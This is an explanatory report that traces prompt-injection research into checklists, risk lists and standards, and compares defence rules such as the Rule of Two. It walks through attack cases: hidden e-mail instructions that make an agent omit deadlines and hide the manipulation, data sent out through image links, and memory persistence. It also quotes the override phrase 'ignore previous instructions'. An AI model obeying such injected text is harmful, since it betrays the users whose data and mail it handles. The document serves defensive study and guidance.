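# Turning Academic Research on LLM Security into Guidance for Non-Specialists

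## What is being translated, and for whom

Large language models (LLMs) power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a growing range of office, coding and customer-service software. Researchers study how to attack these models and publish papers, each with its own set-up, assumptions about the attacker and count of how often the attack worked. Many of the people who must act on the results are developers, managers, buyers and ordinary users with no security training, and few will read the papers. They instead receive a risk list, a checklist, a standard or a set of questions for a vendor.

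*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate 13 models by hiding instructions in e-mails, files and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as a measure of how secure a model is in real use.

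A checklist might shorten the same material to "protect against prompt injection". That advice is correct, but a reader cannot tell from it who the attacker is, which of the firm's systems the attacker could reach, or what to switch off.

### The basic terms

An LLM application is ordinary software with a language model inside. The developer writes standing instructions, the software adds what the user typed and often some fetched material, such as a document or search result, and the model receives all of it as text. An agent is a system in which the model can also use tools to act, for example by sending an e-mail or changing a record.

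Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, attributes the weakness to models not separating instructions from other data in their input. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application, while in indirect injection, the attacker leaves it where the model will later read it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, e-mails, documents, database records and responses from other software as possible places.

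One of the competition's scenarios shows how the indirect form works. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The assistant fetches the inbox, which contains a fake marketing message. The attacker has written an instruction in that message to mark an e-mail about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the model complies, the user gets a tidy summary without the deadline. The attacker needs no access to the user's account or the chat window.

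A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. The user is the attacker here, not the victim as in the e-mail case. Authors do not consistently distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for them, while *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, puts both under prompt injection.

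In data poisoning, the attacker plants bad examples in the data from which a model learns. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from prompt injection mainly by timing, since poisoning happens during training and prompt injection targets systems already in use. The Center for Internet Security uses the word more loosely, writing of injected text that can "poison" the databases an agent consults. An attacker can do this without access to the training data.

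A threat model describes who is attacking, with what access and effort, and for what purpose. The 2026 survey uses a four-part shorthand. For indirect prompt injection, it lists the attacker's position as external, the attacker's knowledge as "black-box" (no view of the model's inner workings), the goal as integrity (making the system do the wrong thing, rather than leak data or stop working), and the persistence as either one-shot or lasting. Dziemian and colleagues needed a more exact model, in which the attacker controls a fixed portion of one outside source, sees which tools the agent has already used but not their full definitions, and cannot adapt to the agent's reply.

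An attack success rate is usually calculated as the percentage of test cases in which an attack achieves the attacker's stated goal, as in *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents. The rate depends heavily on which cases are included. Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt in the competition, including those that contestants never submitted for judging, and found a rate of 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, the rate rose to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

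The measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark of indirect injection, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. The rate also varies with how the injected text reaches the model. In the *LivePI* tests, injection by e-mail worked in 2.0% to 20.0% of cases, depending on the model, while injection through a group chat succeeded uniformly across every model tested. A success rate is therefore of little use to someone assessing their own product unless they know how it was measured. Even a low rate doesn't show that a product is safe, since an agent may process thousands of outside items a day, as Dziemian and colleagues point out.

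A control is a measure that prevents, limits or detects harm. Removing an agent's permission to send mail is a control, and so is keeping a log of what it sent. The advice "protect against prompt injection" names a threat but no control, so the reader has to work out what to do.

### Who reads the advice, and what each reader can change

Developers without security training can do the most. They decide which tools the agent gets, what outside content the model sees, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system records. They usually cannot retrain the model. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injection will not be enough, and they call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text out of decisions about its next step. In most products, only the developer can make these design changes.

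A small firm that buys a finished product can choose the vendor, negotiate the contract, decide what information staff may enter, and leave some connections switched off. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote a checklist for such firms, with help from New Zealand's cyber security agency and an Australian small-business association. Its nine items are statements such as "I know who owns the data" and "I have verified what data the AI tool collects". They cover data, staff training, the vendor's commitment to security and the handling of incidents, all of which an owner can find out or arrange. None mentions prompt injection. The accompanying text describes it, but the glossary defines it as malicious instructions "embedded in user inputs", which leaves out indirect prompt injection. An owner whose assistant reads the firm's incoming mail could reasonably conclude that the danger comes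 only from people typing into the chat window.

Own Your Online's *Help manage security risks when using AI*, the New Zealand government's advice to businesses, similarly names prompt injection and then recommends general steps such as checking outputs and using regularly updated models. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for organisations* gives buyers more specific advice. It recommends logging which documents and links an AI tool opened and which actions it took, and, when something looks wrong, disabling the suspect plug-in and revoking its credentials. A firm can do this without knowing how the model works, but it needs a product that keeps logs and lets users disable plug-ins.

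A manager answering an auditor needs evidence, and can change who is responsible, what the policy requires and which framework the company follows. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of instrument that managers tend to encounter together. The EU AI Act is binding law. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard against which an accredited body can certify a company. The certificate covers the company's processes rather than a particular system, so a certified company could still run an assistant that follows instructions hidden in an e-mail.

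End users have the least control. They can decide what to paste in, which accounts to connect, and whether to approve an action when the software asks. The common advice to check the output helps against invented facts but much less against a concealed attack. In 34 of the 41 competition scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also met separate criteria, which always included hiding the manipulation from the user. Many interfaces show a history of what the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues judge these logs too long and complex for people to inspect in practice.

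### The documents between paper and reader

An attack taxonomy sorts attacks into classes and fixes their names. The standard example is NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, current edition 2025, previous edition 2024). The current edition is intended mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. It divides attacks first by type of system and then by the attacker's objective, so one method can appear in several places. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their single heading of prompt injection to six NIST entries and found that two of these describe identical attacks under different objectives. They were promoting a simpler scheme of their own, but the duplication is easy to confirm from the entry numbers they list.

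A knowledge base such as MITRE ATLAS collects what attackers have done. ATLAS arranges attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal) and technique (the method), and links them to documented examples. Kiribuchi and colleagues say it is most useful to cybersecurity professionals, who already know the older MITRE catalogue it builds on.

A risk list is a short, ranked list meant to raise awareness. OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of web application risks, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a system more power than its task requires). OWASP (2026) writes for developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs. Kiribuchi and colleagues praised the 2025 edition for its clarity but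 noted that it gives limited insight into what an attacker must be able to do, which is most of what a threat model contains.

Suggested actions are a step closer to instructions. According to Dhiman, NIST AI 600-1, a companion to the agency's risk framework, covers twelve risk areas of generative AI and proposes more than two hundred actions. All are voluntary, and a small firm would first have to work out which ones apply to it.

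A standard sets requirements that one organisation can hold another to. The European example is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It followed a technical specification that ETSI (2025) described as 13 principles, expanded into 72 trackable ones. The standard is meant for vendors, system integrators and operators, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*. Its scope excludes academics who build and test AI systems only for research, so it largely leaves out the people who write the attack papers.

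A checklist is a set of instructions that a reader carries out or confirms, like the nine Australian lines. Other checklists are for large organisations. OWASP's *LLM Applications Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist v1.1* (2024) is for executives and for technical, privacy, compliance and legal leaders. GovRAMP, which advises US public bodies on buying cloud products, offers a guide with questions to ask AI providers, but says it is "not a checklist".

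A test suite stays closest to the paper because it keeps the set-up and the condition for passing. An often-cited example is AgentDojo, which tests tool-using agents against indirect injection. Dziemian and colleagues also released an evaluation kit but held back most of the attack texts, so a team using it must supply most of its own.

The table below lists the main documents by date. The dates for the first two versions of the OWASP list come from a security vendor, in Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. In 2026 the focus shifts to agents. Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) covers models that can take real actions through outside tools, and Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes the first joint guidance on agents from the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain,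 Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The latest entry, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, is for developers of the most advanced models. A security firm's co-founder, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that it leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. Nearly all these documents are for people who build, run or govern AI systems, so small buyers have to rely on separate pages such as the Australian one.

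| Date | Document | What it is | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, version 0.5 | Risk list, early version | Trend Micro |
| October 2023 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, version 1.1 | Risk list, revised | Trend Micro |
| 4 January 2024 | NIST AI 100-2, first edition | Attack taxonomy | Vassilev and colleagues |
| 7 May 2024 | OWASP Cybersecurity and Governance Checklist, version 1.1 | Checklist for leaders and security teams | OWASP |
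| 26 July 2024 | NIST AI 600-1, Generative AI Profile | Over 200 suggested actions | Dhiman |
| 17 November 2024 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 | Risk list | OWASP |
| 24 March 2025 | NIST AI 100-2, second edition | Attack taxonomy, with index and glossary | NIST |
| 23 April 2025 | ETSI TS 104 223 | Technical specification, 13 principles | ETSI |
| December 2025 | ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard | ETSI |
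| December 2025 | Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | A vendor's taxonomy, 40 attack techniques | Chang and colleagues |
| 20 April 2026 | Center for Internet Security companion guide on AI and LLMs | Guide to applying existing security practices | Center for Internet Security |
| 1 May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Five-country guidance, over 100 recommendations | Mondaq |
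| 3 August 2026 | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Risk list | OWASP |
| October 2026 | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | Ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | TechRadar |

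## Prompt injection from research paper to written rule

Advice on prompt injection has a short history, and most of its texts are public, so a reader can compare the first papers, from 2022 and 2023, with the rules that organisations published later and see what changed.

### The first demonstrations

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, named the attack "prompt injection" in September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Riley Goodside had just shown that a user could override an application's instructions by typing new ones. In the best-known example, the developer's prompt told GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, to translate the user's text into French. The user told it to ignore that task and print a joke sentence instead, and it did. Willison took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases, because both start when a developer joins trusted instructions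 and a stranger's text into one string.

Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured the effect two months later. They took sample prompts like those OpenAI published for developers, put hostile text where the user's input would go, and counted how often GPT-3 complied. They distinguished goal hijacking, in which the model prints a phrase of the attacker's choice, from prompt leaking, in which it prints the developer's instructions. Against the strongest version of GPT-3 they tested, hijacking worked in more than half of attempts and leaking in about a quarter. The conditions were narrow, since the attacker was the user, the model had no tools, and the worst result was unwanted text on the attacker's own screen.

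Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, planted instructions in web pages, e-mails and code for an application to fetch, so the attacker did not need to use the application directly. They tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and their own applications built on OpenAI models, which could search, send mail and store notes. To avoid exposing real users, they had Bing Chat read hostile pages stored on their own machines. In one demonstration, the chatbot drew personal details out of its user. In another, an e-mail assistant passed a hostile message on to the user's contacts. An instruction saved in an assistant's memory took effect again in a later session.

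Several of these demonstrations ran in home-made applications, and the researchers reported no success rates, so the paper showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Evidence from commercial products came later. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers word their injections, cites EchoLeak, a flaw that could let an outsider extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. It also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000 of them.

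Greshake and colleagues gave advice writers two facts that the 2022 work lacked. The attacker can be someone who never opens the application, and the damage depends on which tools the model can use.

### One OWASP entry in four versions

In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, project leader Steve Wilson recalls collecting papers and blog posts in spring 2023 and summarising them with ChatGPT. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's older list of web application risks and asked it to draft the LLM list in a similar format. Entries in that format have a definition, examples, measures and attack scenarios, but no field for the attacker's access or for a success rate.

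OWASP (2023) dated the first draft, version 0.5, to 1 July 2023, whereas Trend Micro gives a May date. Its one-page entry on prompt injection, LLM01, describes attackers manipulating "a trusted large language model" with crafted prompts, either directly or through a "poisoned" data source. The references, like those in the October version, include the paper by Greshake and colleagues but not the one by Perez and Ribeiro. The draft lists four measures. The first is to limit the model's privileges to the minimum it needs and to require the user's explicit approval before it changes anything. The others are to filter malicious prompts out of untrusted input, to keep untrusted content apart from the user's prompts, and to treat the model itself as an untrusted user.

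In October 2023 OWASP (2023) published version 1.1, which explains the cause. Models "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other", so there is no fool-proof prevention inside the model. The filter has disappeared from the measures. There are now five:

- Give the model its own access tokens, with the least access that its task requires.
- Have the application ask the user before privileged actions, such as sending or deleting e-mail.
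- Mark external content as such.
- Set trust boundaries between the model, outside sources and other software.
- Check inputs and outputs by hand from time to time.

OWASP also warns that a compromised model may hide or alter information before the user sees it, a point many later summaries omit. A person approving an action may therefore be relying on a false description of it.

The scenarios in version 1.1 stay close to the work of Greshake and colleagues. In one, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and text in the page makes the model delete the user's e-mails through a plug-in. In another, the page makes the model insert an image whose web address contains a summary of the conversation. When the user's browser requests the image, it sends that summary to the attacker's server. The entry kept the attacker's position and the role of tools but dropped the names of the tested products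 and the fact that some of them were home-made. OWASP added the measures, since Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated attacks but had not tested whether least privilege or approval prompts would stop them.

Version 1.1 also gives "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, which merges two problems that need different remedies. Limiting what the application can do helps a developer a lot against injection but little against jailbreaking.

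The 2025 edition, which OWASP (2024) published in November 2024, changed the definition more than any other. Prompt injection now occurs when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways", as quoted in the blog post *OWASP LLM01:2025*. The definition no longer mentions an attacker. The scenarios, two of which appear in SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]*, show one reason for the change. A company hides an instruction in a job description to catch applications written with AI. An applicant, unaware of this, asks a model to improve a résumé and sets off the instruction. The wider definition covers this case, even though nobody is attacking the applicant's model. However, "user prompts" misleads readers by suggesting that the text comes from the chat window, as the Australian glossary also does. The entry explains only further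 down that the text can come from a web page or file.

The 2025 entry lists seven measures and brings back filtering. *AISec OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (chipkkang9) reproduces the first as constraining the model's behaviour through its standing instructions. Least privilege is only fourth, after checking the format of outputs and filtering inputs and outputs. Human approval, separation of external content and adversarial testing follow. OWASP does not present the order as a ranking, but a team that works from the top will spend its first effort on wording and filters. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, read the entry as a call for several layers of defence and name least-privilege tools first, so the order did not mislead every reader.

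OWASP released the 2026 edition in August. According to Respan (2026), a company that sells testing software, the entry now covers any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input need not come from a user or be visible on screen, and it can be in an image, an audio track, a tool's output or stored memory. The entry lists three properties of a deployment that make injection worse: trusted and untrusted text share one input, memory carries an injection into later sessions, and tools turn a manipulated answer into a real action. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, quotes the edition's general advice to developers: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." The advice is instead to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails.

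Some of the detail behind that sentence is under another heading, Excessive Agency, now third on the list (LLM03), which includes the case of a mail extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send messages. Respan summarises the remedy as having trusted code hold the credentials and a fixed policy check examine each privileged call before it runs. In December 2025, OWASP also moved risks specific to autonomous agents to a separate top ten, so the developer of an e-mail assistant needs that list as well as LLM01 and LLM03.

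| Version of LLM01 | What the definition turns on | Place of least privilege | Place of input filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 draft | An attacker's crafted prompts | First of four measures | Second |
| October 2023 | An attacker's crafted inputs | First of five | Absent |
| 2025 edition | User prompts with unintended effects | Fourth of seven | Third, together with output filtering |
| 2026 edition | Any input with effects the developer did not intend | Set out in detail under Excessive Agency | Input validation stays under LLM01, according to Respan |

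The OWASP texts don't show a single shift from filtering inputs to limiting what a deceived model can reach, though people often describe the history of this advice that way. The earliest draft listed limiting access first and filtering second. Filtering was gone three months later, then returned in the 2025 edition one place ahead of least privilege. In 2026, the stated aim changed to one based on the assumption that some injections will succeed. Prompt injection has ranked first among OWASP's listed risks throughout, although it would have ranked much lower on the incident data used in 2026.

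### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by inserting the name a visitor types into a command. If the visitor types `Smith`, the command is `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = 'Smith'`. If an attacker types `Smith' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after Smith ends the name early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, so the database returns every customer.

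A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program first sends `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the visitor's text. That text can then only fill the slot marked by the question mark. If the visitor enters `Smith' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with that name and finds none. The developer does not have to recognise an attack or keep a list of dangerous phrases.

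A language model has no equivalent first step that fixes the instructions before it processes the data. All the text it receives forms one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates a likely next token from all the tokens before it, then repeats the calculation.

Developers can label the parts of a prompt. Version 1.1 of the OWASP list suggested ChatML, an OpenAI format that marks the source of each piece of text. Vendors also publish an order of authority. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise it, developer instructions rank above the user's message, and web pages, uploaded files and tool outputs have no authority. Models are trained to follow the labels, but a persuasive piece of text can still outweigh them. Labelling therefore makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction but doesn't rule it out, as the empty slot in a parameterised database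 query does.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is about this difference. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications assumed the two attacks were alike. He calls the comparison dangerous because it leads defenders to expect a proper fix. They may then buy a product that claims to stop prompt injection, or block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an attacker can reword endlessly. He describes current research on detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and marking data as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

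David C proposes a different comparison, with the confused deputy, an older term for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone with less. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". If the model can call tools, the developer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. If that is still unacceptable after the developer has reduced the risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

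The post puts this into practice with a short rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". A firm would not let an unknown correspondent use its internal tools, so it should not let a model use them while reading that correspondent's e-mail. The post still recommends marking external content, which makes attacks harder, and logging tool calls, because failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting.

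The term "confused deputy" already appears in OWASP's version 1.1. The NCSC added a plain warning that the better-known comparison, to SQL injection, leads people to the wrong defence. That message has spread unevenly. According to Respan, the 2026 edition of LLM01 notes that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query. Undated course notes from Loyola Marymount University, however, introduce prompt injection as "Similar to SQL injection". The headline of ThreatDown's article on an earlier warning, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, even attributes the comparison to the NCSC.

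*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), published nine months after the NCSC post, places LLM01 in a category that covers both instruction injection and confused-deputy attacks. It links LLM01 to five entries in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, including SQL injection. That is defensible as a cross-reference, and the survey notes that older work on web security assumed clear trust boundaries that LLMs lack. The link becomes a problem if a developer follows it to the SQL entry and adopts the remedy given there.

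Parts of the comparison still hold. SQL injection and prompt injection both exploit the mixing of instructions and data, and David C himself expects prompt injection to repeat SQL injection's history. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most had protected them, and it took a decade of break-ins to produce better defaults. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* makes a narrower comparison between prompt filters and web application firewalls, which block known attacks on websites. These firewalls help when nobody can repair the application itself, but they are "at best a safety net".

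Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable". This is a judgement about present models, not a proof. Tests in which attackers adapt to a published defence give it some support, but even if a defence fails every such test, a better one could still exist.

### Three rules that keep the mechanism

In 2025 three groups wrote guidance that fits on a page or in a diagram and still explains why an attack works. None of this guidance relies on the model recognising hostile text.

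Willison published the first in June 2025 as *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The danger arises when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then put an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent send out the private data. If any one of the three is missing, that route to theft is closed. EchoLeak fits the pattern, as does the image scenario in OWASP's version 1.1, where displaying an image sends data out even though it doesn't look like communication.

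The trifecta is a rule about data theft. In OWASP's other 2023 scenario, a web page makes the model delete the user's e-mails, which doesn't require any way to send data out. Damianakis and Psounis also mention a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose ability to make changes let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine.

Meta widened the rule in October 2025 in *Agents Rule of Two*. It borrowed the form from the developers of Google's Chromium browser, who use a similar rule for risky code. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

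- **A.** It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own. A person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. The third property now includes deleting a file or altering a record, so the rule covers both the deleted e-mails and the commands on the developer's machine.

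The third text, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025), is for people who build agents. It starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that meet this principle, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

The most restrictive design is the action selector, in which the model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never receives the results, so an injected instruction in a result cannot reach it. In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside content, and the software allows only those calls. In the map-reduce design, a separate model call reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no.

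Two further designs separate planning from reading untrusted text. In the dual-LLM design, one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools. The software passes on the second model's answers as values that the first can move but not read. In code-then-execute, the model writes a small program for the task, and the software runs it. Context minimisation, the last of the six, removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. For instance, the software can turn a customer's question into a database query and then delete the question before the model writes the reply.

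Plan-then-execute restores part of the protection that a parameterised query provides. The system fixes the sequence of actions before the data arrives, and ordinary software enforces it. This protection is outside the model, which is still as easy to confuse as before.

### An e-mail assistant under the Rule of Two

A small accountancy firm might use an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches old messages and client files, and sends replies. The assistant has property A because anyone can write to the firm, property B because it can read client files, and property C because it can send mail. A stranger could email it instructions to find last year's tax returns and send them to an outside address. Under Meta's rule, an assistant with all three properties may not run unattended.

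The firm can remove any one property. Meta describes similar choices for a comparable e-mail bot. To remove A, the firm would limit the assistant to mail from an approved list of senders. The assistant would then ignore new clients, and it would still be exposed if an attacker took over an approved sender's account. To remove B, the firm would let it see only the current message, not old mail or files. It could then acknowledge an enquiry but not answer a question about an invoice. To remove C, the firm would have it write drafts for a person to send. The firm would also have to stop it from loading images or opening links, since either can carry data out.

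For most such firms, the third choice is the least burdensome. The assistant can still find information and compose a reply, but it loses the ability an attacker needs most, which is sending without a person's approval. A test of the setting is also easy to describe. Someone sends the assistant a message asking it to mail a harmless marked file to an outside address, and the firm checks that nothing leaves without approval.

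Suppose the user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to send today's appointments to a colleague. The assistant fixes two steps in advance: read the calendar, then send one e-mail to that colleague. A hostile calendar entry can no longer add a recipient or start a search of client files, but it can still alter the text of the e-mail, because the assistant writes that text after reading the calendar. The colleague might receive a false appointment or a dangerous link.

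Shortly after the Rule of Two appeared, Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent with A and C alone can do harm without touching private data. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' mail and can send messages could distribute spam in the firm's name. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The new label is accurate, but it makes the rule less useful as a simple test, because a team that has removed one property must now consider what the other two still allow.

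Neither the Rule of Two nor the trifecta prevents attacks like the fake marketing message in the competition described earlier. The attacker wanted the assistant to leave a deadline out of its summary, and a missed filing date could cost an accountancy firm as much as a leaked file. An assistant that cannot send, delete or mark anything can still omit the deadline. It satisfies the Rule of Two because it has only A (untrusted input) and B (private data), and it lacks the trifecta's third element, external communication. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not deal with misinformation in an agent's answer.

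It can also be hard to say which inputs are untrustworthy. A firm will think of incoming mail, but Damianakis and Psounis also list tool descriptions and automatically saved memories among the sources that should have no authority. Huang and colleagues describe attackers who hide instructions in the text that tells a model how to use a tool, and tools that turn malicious after the user has approved them. An add-on may therefore give property A to an assistant that reads only internal mail. Saved memory is also a problem because Meta's rule applies to a single session. If an assistant reads a hostile message on Monday and saves an instruction from it, a session on Tuesday that reads no outside mail may still act on that instruction. The firm therefore has to count saved memory as untrusted input.

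An agent may have all three properties only if a person approves its actions, but this approval offers less protection than it seems to. In a review of seven tools that connect models to other software, most of them coding assistants, Huang and colleagues found that users of the code editor Cursor grow tired of confirming commands and approve them in batches. Attackers could also hide a hostile command in text that the screen cuts off. This evidence comes from programming tools and applies to e-mail only by analogy, though someone who approves sixty drafts a day will probably tire in the same way. Approvals work better when they are rare and when the application, rather than the model, displays the recipient and attachments.

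The support for all these rules is mostly argument. Neither Willison nor Meta published a trial showing that teams that followed their rule suffered fewer successful attacks than teams that did not. Researchers have tested some designs enforced by software. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which a program fixes the steps and tracks where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with a security guarantee, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. Damianakis and Psounis caution that even such guarantees cover only the flow of actions and data, so a model can still produce a false summary from hostile text.

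The choice of rule also depends on who has to apply it. Only a developer can adopt plan-then-execute or CaMeL. The owner of the accountancy firm can apply the Rule of Two without knowing how the model works, by asking the vendor what the assistant reads, what it can reach and what it can send or change. The owner can then switch one of these off if the product allows it.

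## What a finding loses when it becomes a checklist item

Willison's trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two do not depend on any measurement. They tell a developer what to remove whether an injection works once in ten tries or once in a thousand. Much other advice does depend on numbers: researchers tried a filter or a training method, fewer attacks succeeded, and someone now recommends it. To judge whether such a result applies to a particular product, a reader may need to know:

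- the attacker's access, meaning what the attacker can read and change
- the attacker's goal
- the number of attempts
- the model and its exact version
- the surrounding system, including tools, permissions and other safeguards
- whether the attacks were fixed in advance or adapted to the defence
- what counted as success, and who or what judged it
- the cost of the defence to normal use
- how uncertain the result is

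### One defence paper, one line of advice

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, trained models to ignore injected instructions without making them distrust everything a tool returns. They used two copies of the same model. A frozen copy generates practice tasks, solves them, and writes injections to hide in the tool outputs. The other copy trains on those tasks, with and without the injections, and learns in both cases to respond as the frozen copy did when there was no injection.

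This design is meant to avoid a side effect of earlier training methods. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job alone. The original model uses its tools to fetch the verification code and completes the change. A model trained with an earlier defence stops and asks the user for the code, apparently because it has learned not to act on anything a tool output suggests.

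On the AgentDojo benchmark, the new training cut the attack success rate for Google's Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. A checklist writer might turn this into "Use a model trained to resist prompt injection". This example is invented, but its length and form are typical.

| Part of the finding | In the paper | In the checklist line |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Controls what one or more tools return, but not the developer's instructions, the user's request or the model | Missing |
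| Goal | An unintended tool call, a disclosure or another harmful action | Only "prompt injection" |
| Attempts | The rate is a share of test runs, not of persistent attackers | Missing |
| Model and version | Gemma-4-12B-it and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, with a further test on Qwen3.8-27B | Only "a model" |
| Surrounding system | Simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tools in AgentDojo, plus two other injection benchmarks | Missing |
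| Fixed or adaptive attacks | Fixed only | Missing |
| Definition of success | A check on the final state of the simulated system | Missing |
| Cost to normal use | Gemma completed 83.5% of tasks without an attack, down from 84.5% | Missing |
| Uncertainty | Three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points around the 1.0% | Missing |

The checklist line keeps the control and the name of the threat but omits Dhouib and colleagues' warning that their method does not replace access control, least privilege or sandboxing (running software where it can reach little else). A firm that treats the line as a complete remedy might give the trained model more permissions than it would have given the old one.

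A defense's effect on normal use needs to appear beside the attack success rate, because an agent that does nothing will also never obey an attacker. PromptGuard 2, a filter that Dhouib and colleagues tested for comparison, cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma from 39.5% to 16.1%. But under attack, the agent completed only 42.9% of its users' tasks with the filter, down from 64.0% without it. With the new training, it completed 80.5%.

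A technique's effect also depends on the model. Spotlighting is a published technique for marking external content, which OWASP advised doing in 2023. In these AgentDojo tests, Nemotron's success rate was almost the same with spotlighting (11.4%) as without it (11.7%), and Gemma's was higher with it (43.9%) than without. Other researchers have measured rates as low as 1% with spotlighting against fixed attacks, so the technique can look excellent or useless depending on the set-up.

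### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. A single attempt fails with probability 1 - p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. A defence that reduces p to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%. If the attacker can make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, the chance rises back to about 63%.

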